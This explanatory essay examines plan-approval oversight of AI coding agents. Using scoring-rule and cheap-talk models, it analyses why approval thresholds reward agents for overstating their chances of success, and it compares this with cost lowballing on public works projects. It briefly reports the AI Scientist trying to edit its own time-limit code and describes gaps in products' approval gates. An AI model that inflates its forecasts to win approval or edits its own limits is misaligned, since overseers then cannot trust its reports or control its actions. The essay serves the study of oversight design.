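# Plan-Approval Oversight and the Incentive for Agents to Understate Risks and Costs

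## Approving a plan on the agent's own forecast

Plan-approval oversight is a way of supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands or operating other software. The agent writes a plan and may act only if a person reads and accepts it. The plan normally includes the agent's own forecast of how the work will go. Relying on forecasts from the party being judged is much older than AI. Contractors and project promoters estimate the cost of work they hope to win, and banks model the risks on which regulators judge them.

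Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database layout, a job programmers call a migration. A coding agent reads the company's code, writes a plan and forecasts a 95% chance of success, a cost of $40, no downtime and no effect on other services. An engineer must then decide whether to approve the plan.

### From proposal to outcome

Under a plan-approval gate, the agent may act only after someone has accepted its plan. Here the engineer is the approver (economists would say "principal"). The engineer receives a proposal, say to copy the table, convert the records, switch the application over and delete the old copy, along with the agent's forecast of how that will turn out.

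The engineer's decision depends on the agent's forecast. Suppose that a finished migration is worth $2,000 to the company, that a failed one costs it $8,000 in repairs and lost orders, and that a refusal leaves everything as it was. The engineer should approve when the chance of success is above 80%, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives the general formula for this break-even probability, which is the value of refusing minus the value of failure, divided by the value of success minus the value of failure. Here that is $8,000 divided by $10,000. If the agent states a 95% chance of success, the engineer should approve and expect an average gain of $1,500. But if the true chance is 75%, approving loses the company $500 on average.

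After a plan is approved, the agent can depart from it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code that set the limit.

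Nobody can check the agent's forecast until an approved migration has run and they can see whether it worked, how much it cost, and whether other services kept running. A refused migration has no outcome, so nobody learns whether the agent's more pessimistic forecasts were right.

### Why the approver leans on the agent's figures

The agent has just read the code, and the engineer may not have opened those files in a year. The engineer could read them or rehearse the migration on a copy of the database, but that might take an afternoon, and the engineer used an agent to save that time. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

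The volume of requests makes this worse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of agent use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the agent's normal limits, and manual approval would have interrupted someone for each one. It also reports that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. In an earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended human approval for decisions too important to delegate, such as a large irreversible payment, but worried that approvers would lack context and that approval would become a "rubber stamp".

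Approvers can also see only part of what an agent does. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were much less sure about decisions and data use behind the scenes. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. A forecast is harder to inspect than a file change because there is no outcome to compare it with at the time of approval.

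So the engineer uses the agent's 95%, and the same 95% determines whether the agent may act. Lovén and Tarkoma model an agent that also receives a score for accuracy, and describe its report as "paid for twice, once for being accurate and once for what it authorizes". The migration agent's position is arguably worse, because unless someone at the company later compares forecasts with results, its only reward for a forecast is permission to act.

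### Three ways for an approved forecast to be too favourable

Suppose the company approves a hundred such plans, each with a forecast 95% chance of success, and only eighty succeed. The agent may be a poor forecaster, the approver may have favoured plans whose forecasts happened to be too high, or the agent may have deliberately overstated the chances. These explanations call for different remedies, and the company cannot tell them apart from the hundred results alone.

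A poor forecaster does not know enough. For example, the agent may have scheduled the migration for 1:30 a.m. without knowing that a reporting job locks the customer table every night at 2:00, because nothing in the code mentions the job. Its 95% forecast is still sincere. If an agent's sincere forecasts are too favourable on average, it has an optimism bias, which better information or a record of earlier migrations should help correct.

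Choosing between plans can lead to disappointment even when the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose the engineer asks for five different plans, each of which would actually cost $60. The estimates range from $40 to $80 and average $60. The engineer picks the plan estimated at $40 and pays $60. This is called the selection effect, and it occurs because the plan that looks best tends to be one whose estimate was too favorable. It happens even when the agents are honest, so the engineer has to expect the winning estimate to be too low and correct for that.

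In the remaining case, the agent has the information but gives a figure that does not reflect it. Everything the agent has read supports a 75% chance of success, which is below the engineer's threshold for approval, but the plan states 95%. Stating a cost or risk below what one believes in order to win approval is usually called lowballing. Since the agent already had enough information, the solution is to change the reward for a favourable number, not to supply more information.

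The words "belief" and "in order to" fit a contractor better than a language model, but a model without intentions can still shade its forecasts. Suppose a developer trains the agent on thousands of tasks and reinforces whatever it did in the runs that ended with an approved and finished job. Plans with a higher stated chance of success were approved more often, so training strengthens the habit of writing higher numbers. The model never needs to estimate 75% and decide to write 95%. Selection can have the same effect without any training, if a company tries several models and keeps the one whose plans are approved most often.

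Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. Once approval depends on stated confidence, the report with the highest payoff differs from the honest one. This result depends on the shape of the payoff and assumes nothing about how the agent reasons, so it holds for both a rational calculator and a neural network that adjusts its weights step by step. A given training method may not arrive at that report; they prove that it does only under stated conditions. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar force from the developer's side, in which optimising an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

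In practice, checking whether the agent's forecast changes with the stakes is more useful than asking whether the agent meant to mislead. If it gives 75% when nothing depends on the answer and 95% when approval does, it is shading its forecast, whatever its intent. If it gives 95% both times, the result is less informative, because the agent could be sincerely mistaken or training could have raised its answers in every setting.

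### Calibration and the Brier score

A single migration cannot show that 95% was wrong, because a 95% forecast allows for failure one time in twenty. Over many forecasts one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the migrations that a calibrated agent puts at 95%, about 95 in a hundred succeed. (The theoretical papers often use the word differently. Lovén and Tarkoma call a report calibrated when it equals the reporter's own probability, which is closer to honesty. An honest but ignorant agent passes their test and fails the ordinary one.)

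Rewarding good forecasts requires a formula that scores each forecast against the outcome. The formula is a proper scoring rule if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. It is the squared difference between the outcome, coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the stated probability, so lower scores are better.

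Suppose a forecaster believes that a migration has a 60% chance of success. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the expected loss as p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², where p is the forecaster's belief and r is the reported probability. Honestly reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The table adds two more reports and, for comparison, a scoring rule without the squaring.

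| Stated chance | Brier loss if it succeeds | Brier loss if it fails | Expected Brier loss at a believed 60% | Expected loss without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | **0.24** | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | **0.33** | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A company that scored its agents by the absolute size of their errors would teach them to exaggerate, because the best report would be 100%. Squaring the errors fixes this because the expected Brier loss equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is the forecaster's belief and r is the report. The forecaster can't change the first term, which *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, identifies as the minimum loss. The second term, here 0.3² = 0.09, is zero only when the report equals the belief.

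That guarantee holds only on average. The migration succeeds 60% of the time, and when it does, the forecaster who said 90% scores better than the one who said 60% (0.01 against 0.16, where lower is better). Over a handful of outcomes, the forecaster who exaggerates can easily appear more accurate.

Calibration is also not all that one wants from a forecast. Take 200 migrations of which 160 succeed. An agent that says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which ones to approve, and its average Brier score is 0.16. A more discerning agent says 95% for one half, where 95 succeed, and 65% for the other half, where 65 succeed. It scores 0.1375. An agent that says 95% for all 200 scores 0.1825. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out the decomposition behind these figures: average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is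 the score from quoting the overall success rate every time (0.16 here). The discerning agent gains 0.0225 through discrimination, and the agent that always says 95% loses 0.0225 through miscalibration. (Some papers, this one included, add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every number.)

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. If the engineer requires a forecast of at least 80% to approve a plan, an agent that believes its plan has a 60% chance of success can get it approved by reporting 90%. This worsens the agent's expected Brier score by 0.09, which it may well accept in exchange for approval.

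### How current products ask for approval

Coding agents already have gates of this kind, both for whole plans and for single actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In its plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan but cannot edit them until the user approves the plan (except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions). Once the plan is ready, the user can let the agent proceed without routine prompts, accept the plan but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* describes a similar review card for its code editor and warns that approving a plan and approving tool actions are "separate decisions".

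OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in the usual setting Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the sandbox, but asks before it edits anything outside or uses the network. Such restrictions can be incomplete. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, for example, the approval gate covers the editing tools but not the shell, so an agent could still use the shell to write to a file before anyone has approved the plan.

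Some products proceed with a plan if the user doesn't respond. According to *Interactive Planning*, Cognition's agent Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds, unless the user clicks "Wait for my approval". Google's agent Jules shows its steps and assumptions beside an approve button, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* notes that a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away.

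Other products replace the human approver with a second model. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier reviews actions before they run. Codex users can route approval requests to a reviewer agent. In January 2026, Google added a "Planning Critic" to Jules for plans that no human will approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that it reduced task failure rates by 9.5%.

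The migration agent's forecast is more explicit than most of what these products show users. Microsoft describes plans made up of implementation steps, relevant files and verification steps, with no probability or price. Users have asked for prices. A reply to one such request, in the Cursor code editor's forum thread *Pre-execution cost estimate / confirmation for expensive operations*, said that an exact estimate is "technically hard" because the cost depends on what the agent does once it is running, but that a rough one is possible in principle. Even without such estimates, a plan that lists three affected files implicitly forecasts that no others will be affected.

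In two products, the agent's stated confidence has determined whether its plan needs approval. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced green, yellow and red confidence ratings and had Devin wait for approval only when it was unsure of its plan. Cognition found that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end with the user merging the code. This is evidence that the ratings separate stronger sessions from weaker ones. But merge rates of 80% for green and 40% for red would fit the finding, as would 20% and 10%, so an approver can learn little from it about how closely the agent's confidence matches its actual success rate.

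The other case is a GitHub feature, still in public preview, for agents that sort and label issues, the entries in a project's list of bugs and requests. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* explains that the agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. Under the default setting, "Cautious", high-confidence changes take effect at once and the rest wait for a person to review them. The stakes are small because the feature covers changes such as labeling, assigning and closing issues. GitHub tells users to treat these approvals as a convenience and to rely on permissions for security.

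## How an approval threshold rewards inflated forecasts

Suppose an agent proposes a new search index, which is cheaper to undo than a database migration. It would earn the company $6,000 if it works and cost $4,000 to remove if it fails, so the engineer should approve it when the chance of success is above 0.4. Suppose also that the true chances of success for such proposals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An engineer who knew each plan's true chance would approve those above 0.4 and gain the company an average of $1,800 per proposal, counting refusals as zero. In practice the engineer has only the agent's estimate, so how much of the $1,800 the company gets depends on what the agent loses by misstating the chance.

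### Forecasts that nobody scores

Suppose the engineer approves any plan with a stated chance of success of at least 0.4 and never compares the forecast with the result. An agent that gains from approval and loses nothing by misstating the chance will state at least 0.4 for every plan, even a hopeless one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only changes the number agents state. Approving every plan still earns an average of $1,000 per proposal, because the average plan has an even chance of success. Migration plans need a 0.8 chance to break even, so if their chances have the same spread, approving all of them loses money on average. The engineer should then refuse every migration, including those with a true 95% chance of success.

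Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, because sending it costs nothing and nobody can verify it. The classic model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver is not naive, and discounts the message according to the sender's known interests. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender ends up revealing only a range in which the true value lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' interests are. (One of their proofs contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected. The theorem itself was right.)

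Suppose a plan needs between 0 and 10 hours of review, with every value equally likely, and the agent always wants one hour less than the plan needs. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the hours allotted and the hours it wants. If the engineer believed exact figures, the agent would understate them by an hour. The engineer would learn to add the hour back, the agent would then understate by two, and so on. The agent can credibly send only two messages, each giving a range: "up to seven hours" and "more than seven". The engineer allots the middle of the range, which is 3.5 hours after the first message and 8.5 after the second. An agent whose plan needs exactly seven hours wants six, which is 2.5 hours from both allotments, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Agents whose plans need less review prefer the first message and those whose plans need more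 prefer the second, so both are believable. If the agent wanted to cut the review by 2.5 hours or more, the engineer could not rely on even these two messages.

An agent that wants only approval is the extreme case. It wants approval as much for a plan with a 10% chance of success as for one with a 90% chance, so the engineer can't tell the two apart from anything it says. The engineer can learn more if the agent bears some of the loss from failure. If the agent would rather be refused when the chance is below 20%, the engineer can infer from a request for approval that the chance is at least 20%. Such plans succeed 60% of the time on average, which is good enough for the search index (the engineer would gain $1,600 per proposal) but not for the migration.

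### Adding a penalty for inaccuracy

A score gives the agent something to lose. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the approver first announces a rule for approving plans, and the agent then chooses what to report. The model has five ingredients:

- *p* is the true chance that the plan succeeds. The agent knows it and the approver does not.
- *r* is the chance that the agent reports.
- *q(r)* is the probability that the approver accepts a plan reported at *r*. With a simple bar, it is 0 below the bar and 1 at or above it.
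- *γ* (gamma) is what approval is worth to the agent.
- *β* (beta) is the weight that the agent's payoff puts on accuracy.

Under the Brier score, the agent chooses *r* to maximise

γq(r) − β(r − p)².

The second term is β times the extra Brier loss that the agent should expect from reporting *r* instead of *p*. Only the ratio γ/β affects the agent's choice. The largest possible Brier loss is 1, for stating certainty and being wrong, so γ/β is the value of approval as a fraction of the heaviest penalty. In Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, the break-even chance equals 0.4, as it does for the search index, and γ/β = 0.09, so approval is worth 9% of the heaviest penalty.

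The obvious bar is 0.4. An agent whose plan falls short of it can report honestly, be refused and get a payoff of zero. Or it can report exactly 0.4, the smallest exaggeration that works, and get γ − β(0.4 − p)². Exaggerating pays when

(0.4 − p)² < γ/β = 0.09, that is, when 0.4 − p < 0.3, or p > 0.1.

So a plan with just over a 10% chance of success can be approved, and the engineer loses an average of about $3,000 on such a plan. Across all proposals the engineer now gains $1,350, which is more than with cheap talk but $450 less than the ideal.

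If the bar is 0.7 instead, the same algebra gives (0.7 − p)² < 0.09, or p > 0.4. Exactly the plans above the break-even chance are approved, so the engineer collects the full $1,800. The table shows five plans under both bars.

| True chance | Report with the bar at 0.4 | Result | Report with the bar at 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | refused | 0.05 | refused |
| 0.25 | **0.40** | approved | 0.25 | refused |
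| 0.50 | 0.50 | approved | **0.70** | approved |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | approved | **0.70** | approved |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | approved | 0.80 | approved |

Agents with plans between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, because a higher report would be less accurate and gain them nothing. Lovén and Tarkoma call this figure the reserve. Under the Brier score, it equals the break-even chance plus √(γ/β), here 0.4 + 0.3. The reserve does not depend on how many good and bad plans there are, which almost entirely determined the engineer's decision with cheap talk. It does depend on the scoring rule, and is about 0.62 in the same example under another proper score they try.

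### Why the best bar produces false reports

With the threshold at 0.7, the engineer makes every decision correctly but relies on many false forecasts. Could a better rule produce both correct decisions and honest reports?

A Brier penalty does not keep the agent honest if approval depends on its report. Wherever a slightly higher report brings a slightly better chance of approval, the agent's gain from exaggerating is proportional to the exaggeration, while the penalty is proportional to its square. An exaggeration of 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001β, where β is the penalty's weight. For a small enough exaggeration, the gain exceeds the penalty, so the honest report is never the agent's best choice. The only rules that keep the agent honest ignore the report and approve everything, nothing or a fixed share of plans, so they cannot separate good plans from bad.

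The gentlest rule that uses the report raises the probability of approval in a straight line, say q(r) = r. In the running example, every agent then overstates by the same 0.045 (except near the top of the scale), and the engineer can subtract it. But this rule approves a plan with a true chance of 0.3 about a third of the time, and refuses a plan with a true chance of 0.8 about 15% of the time. An engineer who wants to approve every plan above 0.4 and none below it needs a rule with a jump or a bend. The exaggeration then varies from plan to plan (0.2 for a plan at 0.5, none for a plan at 0.8), so the engineer cannot subtract it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a straight-line rule is never the approver's best choice if a workable bar exists, which is why they call optimal oversight "self-undermining".

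Making the bar gradual does not make the agents report honestly. Suppose the engineer never approves below 0.55, always approves from 0.7 up, and becomes steadily more likely to approve in between. This rule sorts the plans as well as a hard bar does, and the agents send the same reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that under every rule that sorts perfectly, the reserve (here 0.7) is the lowest report that guarantees approval, so agents with middling plans always have a reason to inflate their reports to reach it.

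Boutilier (2011) described part of this problem earlier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a rented banquet hall, and asks a forecaster for the chance of rain. Because the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, under an ordinary proper score the forecaster will overstate the chance of rain whenever the true chance falls just short of the mayor's threshold. Boutilier proved that a scoring scheme restores honesty only if it subtracts the forecaster's own stake in the decision. For an agent, that would mean a penalty for getting its plan approved. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier with identifying the underlying conflict. They show that the approver's best rule creates it, and that an approver who cannot impose such a penalty can still make the right decisions.

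The false reports do no harm if the engineer uses the figure only to decide whether to approve the plan. But suppose the on-call team also uses it to plan the night's staffing. Plans reported at exactly 0.7 have true chances of success between 0.4 and 0.7, and they succeed 55% of the time. The team will be short of people, and it can't identify the weak plans by correcting the reported figures.

The engineer also has to stick to the 0.7 bar. A report of 0.6 falls below it but, taken at face value, describes a plan worth doing, so the engineer may be tempted to approve it. If agents come to expect approval at 0.6, that becomes the real bar, and plans with a true chance of 0.3 start to pass. Someone reviewing the process might make the same mistake on a larger scale. Because the company breaks even at 0.4, the reviewer might think a bar of 0.7 is too cautious, but lowering it to 0.4 would let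 through every plan with a true chance above 0.1.

### When approval is worth too much

Reports cannot exceed 1, so with a break-even chance of 0.4, the reserve 0.4 + √(γ/β) is possible only while √(γ/β) is at most 0.6, or γ/β at most 0.36. Above that, no bar alone keeps out all the bad plans. If γ/β is 0.64, an agent will exaggerate by up to 0.8, so even if the engineer demands a stated chance of 100%, agents will claim it for every plan with a true chance above 0.2. Once γ/β reaches 1, even an agent whose plan is certain to fail loses nothing by claiming it is certain to succeed. At that point, the engineer could keep out the bad plans by approving only 36% of the reports of 100%, chosen by lottery. But this also refuses most of the good plans and brings in $648 per proposal, less than the $1,000 from approving everything. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that keeps out the bad plans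 does better, and leave open which rule is best overall.

The limit on γ/β is the square of the distance from the break-even chance to 1, so it is tighter for cautious approvers, whose break-even chance is high. This makes a threshold on stated confidence least effective for the plans where a mistake costs most. For the migration, the limit is 0.2² = 0.04. An agent with γ/β = 0.09 would pose no problem when it proposes a search index, but the engineer could not screen its migration plans with any threshold. Even with the threshold at 100%, migrations with a true chance of 0.7 would get through, at an average loss of $1,000 each. For an action that is worth taking only at 95% or better, the limit is 0.0025.

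The limit depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score has no limit unless its penalty is capped, because the penalty for a failed plan grows without bound as the plan's stated chance of success approaches certainty. With a break-even chance of 0.4 and γ/β = 1, for example, an approval bar of about 0.94 would still separate plans above the break-even chance from those below it.

### When the approver misjudges the agent

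The engineer has to know that γ/β is 0.09 to set the bar at 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that both quantities come from the agent's training, which the approver usually did not do. If the true ratio is 0.16, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.4, so a bar of 0.7 lets in plans from 0.3 upwards. If it is 0.04, agents exaggerate by at most 0.2, and the engineer refuses worthwhile plans between 0.4 and 0.5.

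Either mistake costs only $50 per proposal, because the plans that the engineer gets wrong are close to break-even. Boutilier reached a similar conclusion about subtracting the forecaster's stake from the score. If the decision maker knows that stake to within some margin, the forecaster can gain at most twice the margin by misreporting, and the harm to the decision maker is also limited. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for one agent. Several agents whose ratios differ widely are harder to handle, since each needs its own bar.

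The reports can help an engineer estimate the ratio γ/β. If the model is right, a bar at 0.7 produces a cluster of reports at exactly 0.7 and none between there and the highest refused report. Honest forecasts of varied plans would not leave such a gap, and its width is √(γ/β). If refused reports stop at 0.3 instead of 0.4, the gap is 0.4 wide instead of 0.3, and the engineer can work out that the bar should be 0.8.

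This analysis assumes that the agent always makes the report with the highest payoff, but some senders don't exaggerate even when they would gain from it. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied senders who can lie but are worse off for doing so, and cited experiments suggesting that people dislike lying. Under a bar of 0.7, an honest agent reports a 0.6 plan as 0.6, and the engineer refuses it. With only honest agents, that bar costs the engineer $450 per proposal, the same as a bar of 0.4 costs with only strategic ones. If half the agents are of each kind, either bar costs the engineer $225 per proposal on average, and a compromise at 0.55 costs about $113. So the engineer needs to know how likely the agent is to exaggerate, as well as what approval is worth to it. For a language model, that likelihood depends partly on training, which Lovén and colleagues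 discuss in their paper on the credibility trilemma.

A higher bar offsets deliberate exaggeration by a predictable amount, but sincere optimism adds to the exaggeration and would need its own correction. If an agent sincerely believes that a plan with a 0.3 chance of success has a 0.4 chance, it will report 0.7, as it would for a plan that really had a 0.4 chance. That report puts the plan right at the edge of approval.

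### Forecasts of several things at once

The model represents each plan with a single number, but the migration agent also forecasts cost, downtime and effects on other services. An agent that reports several figures can choose which to distort and by how much. Lovén and Tarkoma show that their impossibility result holds unchanged in this case, but the remedy does not extend to it as neatly.

Suppose the engineer wants at least a 0.4 chance that the index works and at least a 0.4 chance that it causes no downtime, and the agent's Brier losses on the two forecasts are added together. Raising both thresholds to 0.7 to offset inflated forecasts would lead the engineer to refuse some plans that meet both requirements. A plan at 0.4 and 0.8 sits exactly on the edge of approval, as it should, because the agent has to inflate only one forecast and the penalty, 0.3² = 0.09, equals what approval is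 worth to it. But with a plan at 0.45 and 0.45, the agent has to inflate both forecasts, for a penalty of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. That is more than approval is worth, so the agent reports honestly and the engineer refuses the plan. Lovén and Tarkoma describe this as a rounding of the corners of the approved region. If the engineer instead requires a single weighted total of the two chances, the edge of the region is a straight line and the problem mostly disappears. Under scores other than Brier, the penalty for an exaggeration also depends on its direction, and there is no equally simple correction.

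A forecast that nobody scores is a bigger problem. If the company checks whether the index worked but never checks whether it slowed down other services, an agent can still predict whatever slowdown will get the plan approved, without penalty, while keeping its scored forecast honest.

### Plans that never run

In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the penalty for inaccuracy applies whether or not the approver accepts the plan, so an agent with a 0.3 plan reports 0.3 when it expects a refusal. But a refused plan has no outcome to compare with the 0.3. If the engineer does the job by hand instead, the company can use the outcome to judge the engineer's work but not the agent's plan.

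Boutilier's mayor doesn't have this problem, because the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony takes place. As Boutilier notes, Othman and Sandholm had already examined the harder case in 2010, where only the chosen option's result is seen. Their forecasters had no stake in the decision, yet ordinary proper scores still failed to ensure honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster who cares only about accuracy compares two designs for the index, one with a 60% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, and the engineer builds whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the engineer builds the better design and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster claims that the better design has only a 1% chance and reports the other honestly, the engineer builds the worse one. The expected loss then falls to 0.0475, because that design will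 almost certainly fail, as forecast.

An agent that does want approval responds differently, and a detail that would otherwise be harmless affects its behaviour. If γ/β stays at 0.09 and the bar at 0.7, but the developer penalises the agent for its Brier loss only on approved plans, even an honest forecast carries an expected loss of p(1 − p) that the agent can avoid by being refused. Avoiding that loss is worth more to the agent than approval unless the plan has at least a 0.9 chance of success. Agents whose plans have a chance of success between 0.4 and 0.9 therefore do better to report a low figure and be refused, and the engineer's gain drops from $1,800 to $550 per proposal.

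Now suppose the developer gives the agent a score of one minus its Brier loss on each approved plan. If every plan were scored, adding the constant would not change the agent's incentives. But when only approved plans count, the agent gets the constant only if its plan is approved. Even a plan that is certain to fail, reported at 0.7, earns 0.51 on top of the value of approval. Every agent then forecasts high enough to be approved, and the engineer is back to $1,000 per proposal, the same as with no score. A smaller constant, 0.24 in this example, would put the cutoff back at 0.4, but to find it the engineer would again have to know what approval is worth to the agent.

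Because refused plans are not scored, the gap between reports also stops being a useful clue. An agent that expects a refusal can report 0.05 or 0.65 without penalty, so figures below the threshold are uninformative. The engineer could get real outcomes by approving a few low-rated plans at random and accepting the failures, or by trying refused plans on a copy of the site, but each trial takes up some of the time that the forecast was supposed to save.

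## Deception, optimism and selection in large public projects

A government deciding whether to build a railway is in much the same position as the engineer. The city or agency that wants the line supplies the forecasts of cost and passenger numbers, and nobody can check them until the line opens. Governments have approved roads, railways, bridges and tunnels on this basis for about a century, so researchers can compare many of the forecasts with the actual costs and passenger or traffic numbers.

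### The record of costs and traffic

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, assembled the first large sample. In four years they found cost data on 343 transport projects and discarded 85 because the data were not good enough. The remaining 258 projects, in 20 countries on five continents, opened between 1927 and 1998 and were worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. For each, they compared the construction cost at completion with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. The difference, as a percentage of the estimate, is the cost overrun.

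| Projects in the sample | Average overrun | Spread (standard deviation, in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 167 roads | 20% | 30 |
| 33 bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| 58 rail lines | 45% | 38 |
| All 258 together | 28% | 39 |

Of the 258 projects, 86% cost more than estimated. The overruns varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average overrun or larger. An approver who added the average overrun of 28% to every estimate would get the total budget roughly right but still be badly wrong about many individual projects.

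The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Estimates usually become more accurate as the design advances, so an overrun measured from the signing of the contracts is usually smaller than one measured from the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the estimate at the decision to build because they wanted to know how well informed the decision makers were. For the same reason, it makes sense to measure an AI agent's overruns from the forecast the approver read.

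They also found no improvement over time, either in the 111 projects with a known year of decision or in the 246 with a known year of completion. Because the projects vary so much, they could have missed a modest improvement, but decades of better data and methods should have produced a larger one.

Forecasts of use were worse than forecasts of cost for railways and much better for roads. Flyvbjerg (2005) reports in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* that passenger traffic on 25 rail projects averaged 51% below the forecast. For the twelve urban rail projects with data on both cost and traffic, costs averaged 40% above the estimate and traffic 48% below it, so the cost per passenger was roughly 2.7 times what was planned. On 183 roads, traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often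 as too high.

Flyvbjerg's group later enlarged the cost data to 806 projects and then to 2,062, adding data on benefits and including dams, power plants and buildings. In the largest set, costs averaged about 40% above estimates, and benefits were somewhat below estimates. None of these samples is random, because the researchers included every project with usable data. They argue that the true overruns are probably higher, since managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their accounts. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

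### The case for deliberate lowballing

The 2002 paper, subtitled "Error or Lie?", concludes that the underestimates were lies. It calls the practice strategic misrepresentation, which means understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Honest errors should be too high about as often as they are too low, but these estimates were usually too low. Nor did the paper find optimism a convincing explanation, because honest optimists should have learned from decades of overruns and the forecasters had not. That left incentives as the explanation, since a low estimate helps a project win approval and forecasters seldom face consequences for being wrong.

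This is an inference from a pattern of numbers, but interviews also support it. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. One young planner had estimated that a light-rail extension would carry 2,000 to 3,000 passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to show 12,000 to 15,000, which he thought necessary to justify a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project and have someone else revise the figures. Another planner had repeatedly raised the passenger forecast and lowered the cost forecast for a local politician. After the project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake.

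Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain in 2004. A planner at a local transport authority told them that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on to politicians who know that a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. Another interviewee described the approval stage as "passing the test".

The planner who refused to change her forecast shows that a supervisor who can replace forecasters will end up with favourable forecasts even if some forecasters refuse to lie. *Explaining cost overruns of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects using a signalling game* (2013) formally models the incentive to understate costs, with a promoter who knows more about the costs than the body that decides on the project.

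The interviews show that lowballing happens and how it is done, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, though he still thought the abuse "nearly universal". Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote in 2002 that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause of cost underestimates, and that doing so would require interviewing forecasters on many projects.

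### The case for sincere optimism

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered a different explanation, the planning fallacy. People forecast a project by imagining how it will go, step by step, and pay too little attention to how similar projects went. They leave out most of what can go wrong, so their forecast is too favourable even though they believe it.

Kahneman gives the example of a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, with answers from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

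In 2005 Flyvbjerg doubted that optimism could explain the record of public works. Most experiments on optimism had used simple tasks and non-professionals, and he thought it unlikely that a whole profession would repeat the same mistake for seventy years. The curriculum story weakens that objection, because the expert already had the relevant experience but did not use it until someone asked. Railway forecasters also get slow feedback, since a line may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecaster has moved to another job.

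Many forecasts could result from either deception or optimism. When the owner of the Channel Tunnel sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction cost 80% more than forecast. The World Bank calls this kind of forecasting the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". A promoter may forecast this way because a low figure helps sell shares, or because no particular disaster seems likely and the promoter forgets that some disaster usually happens.

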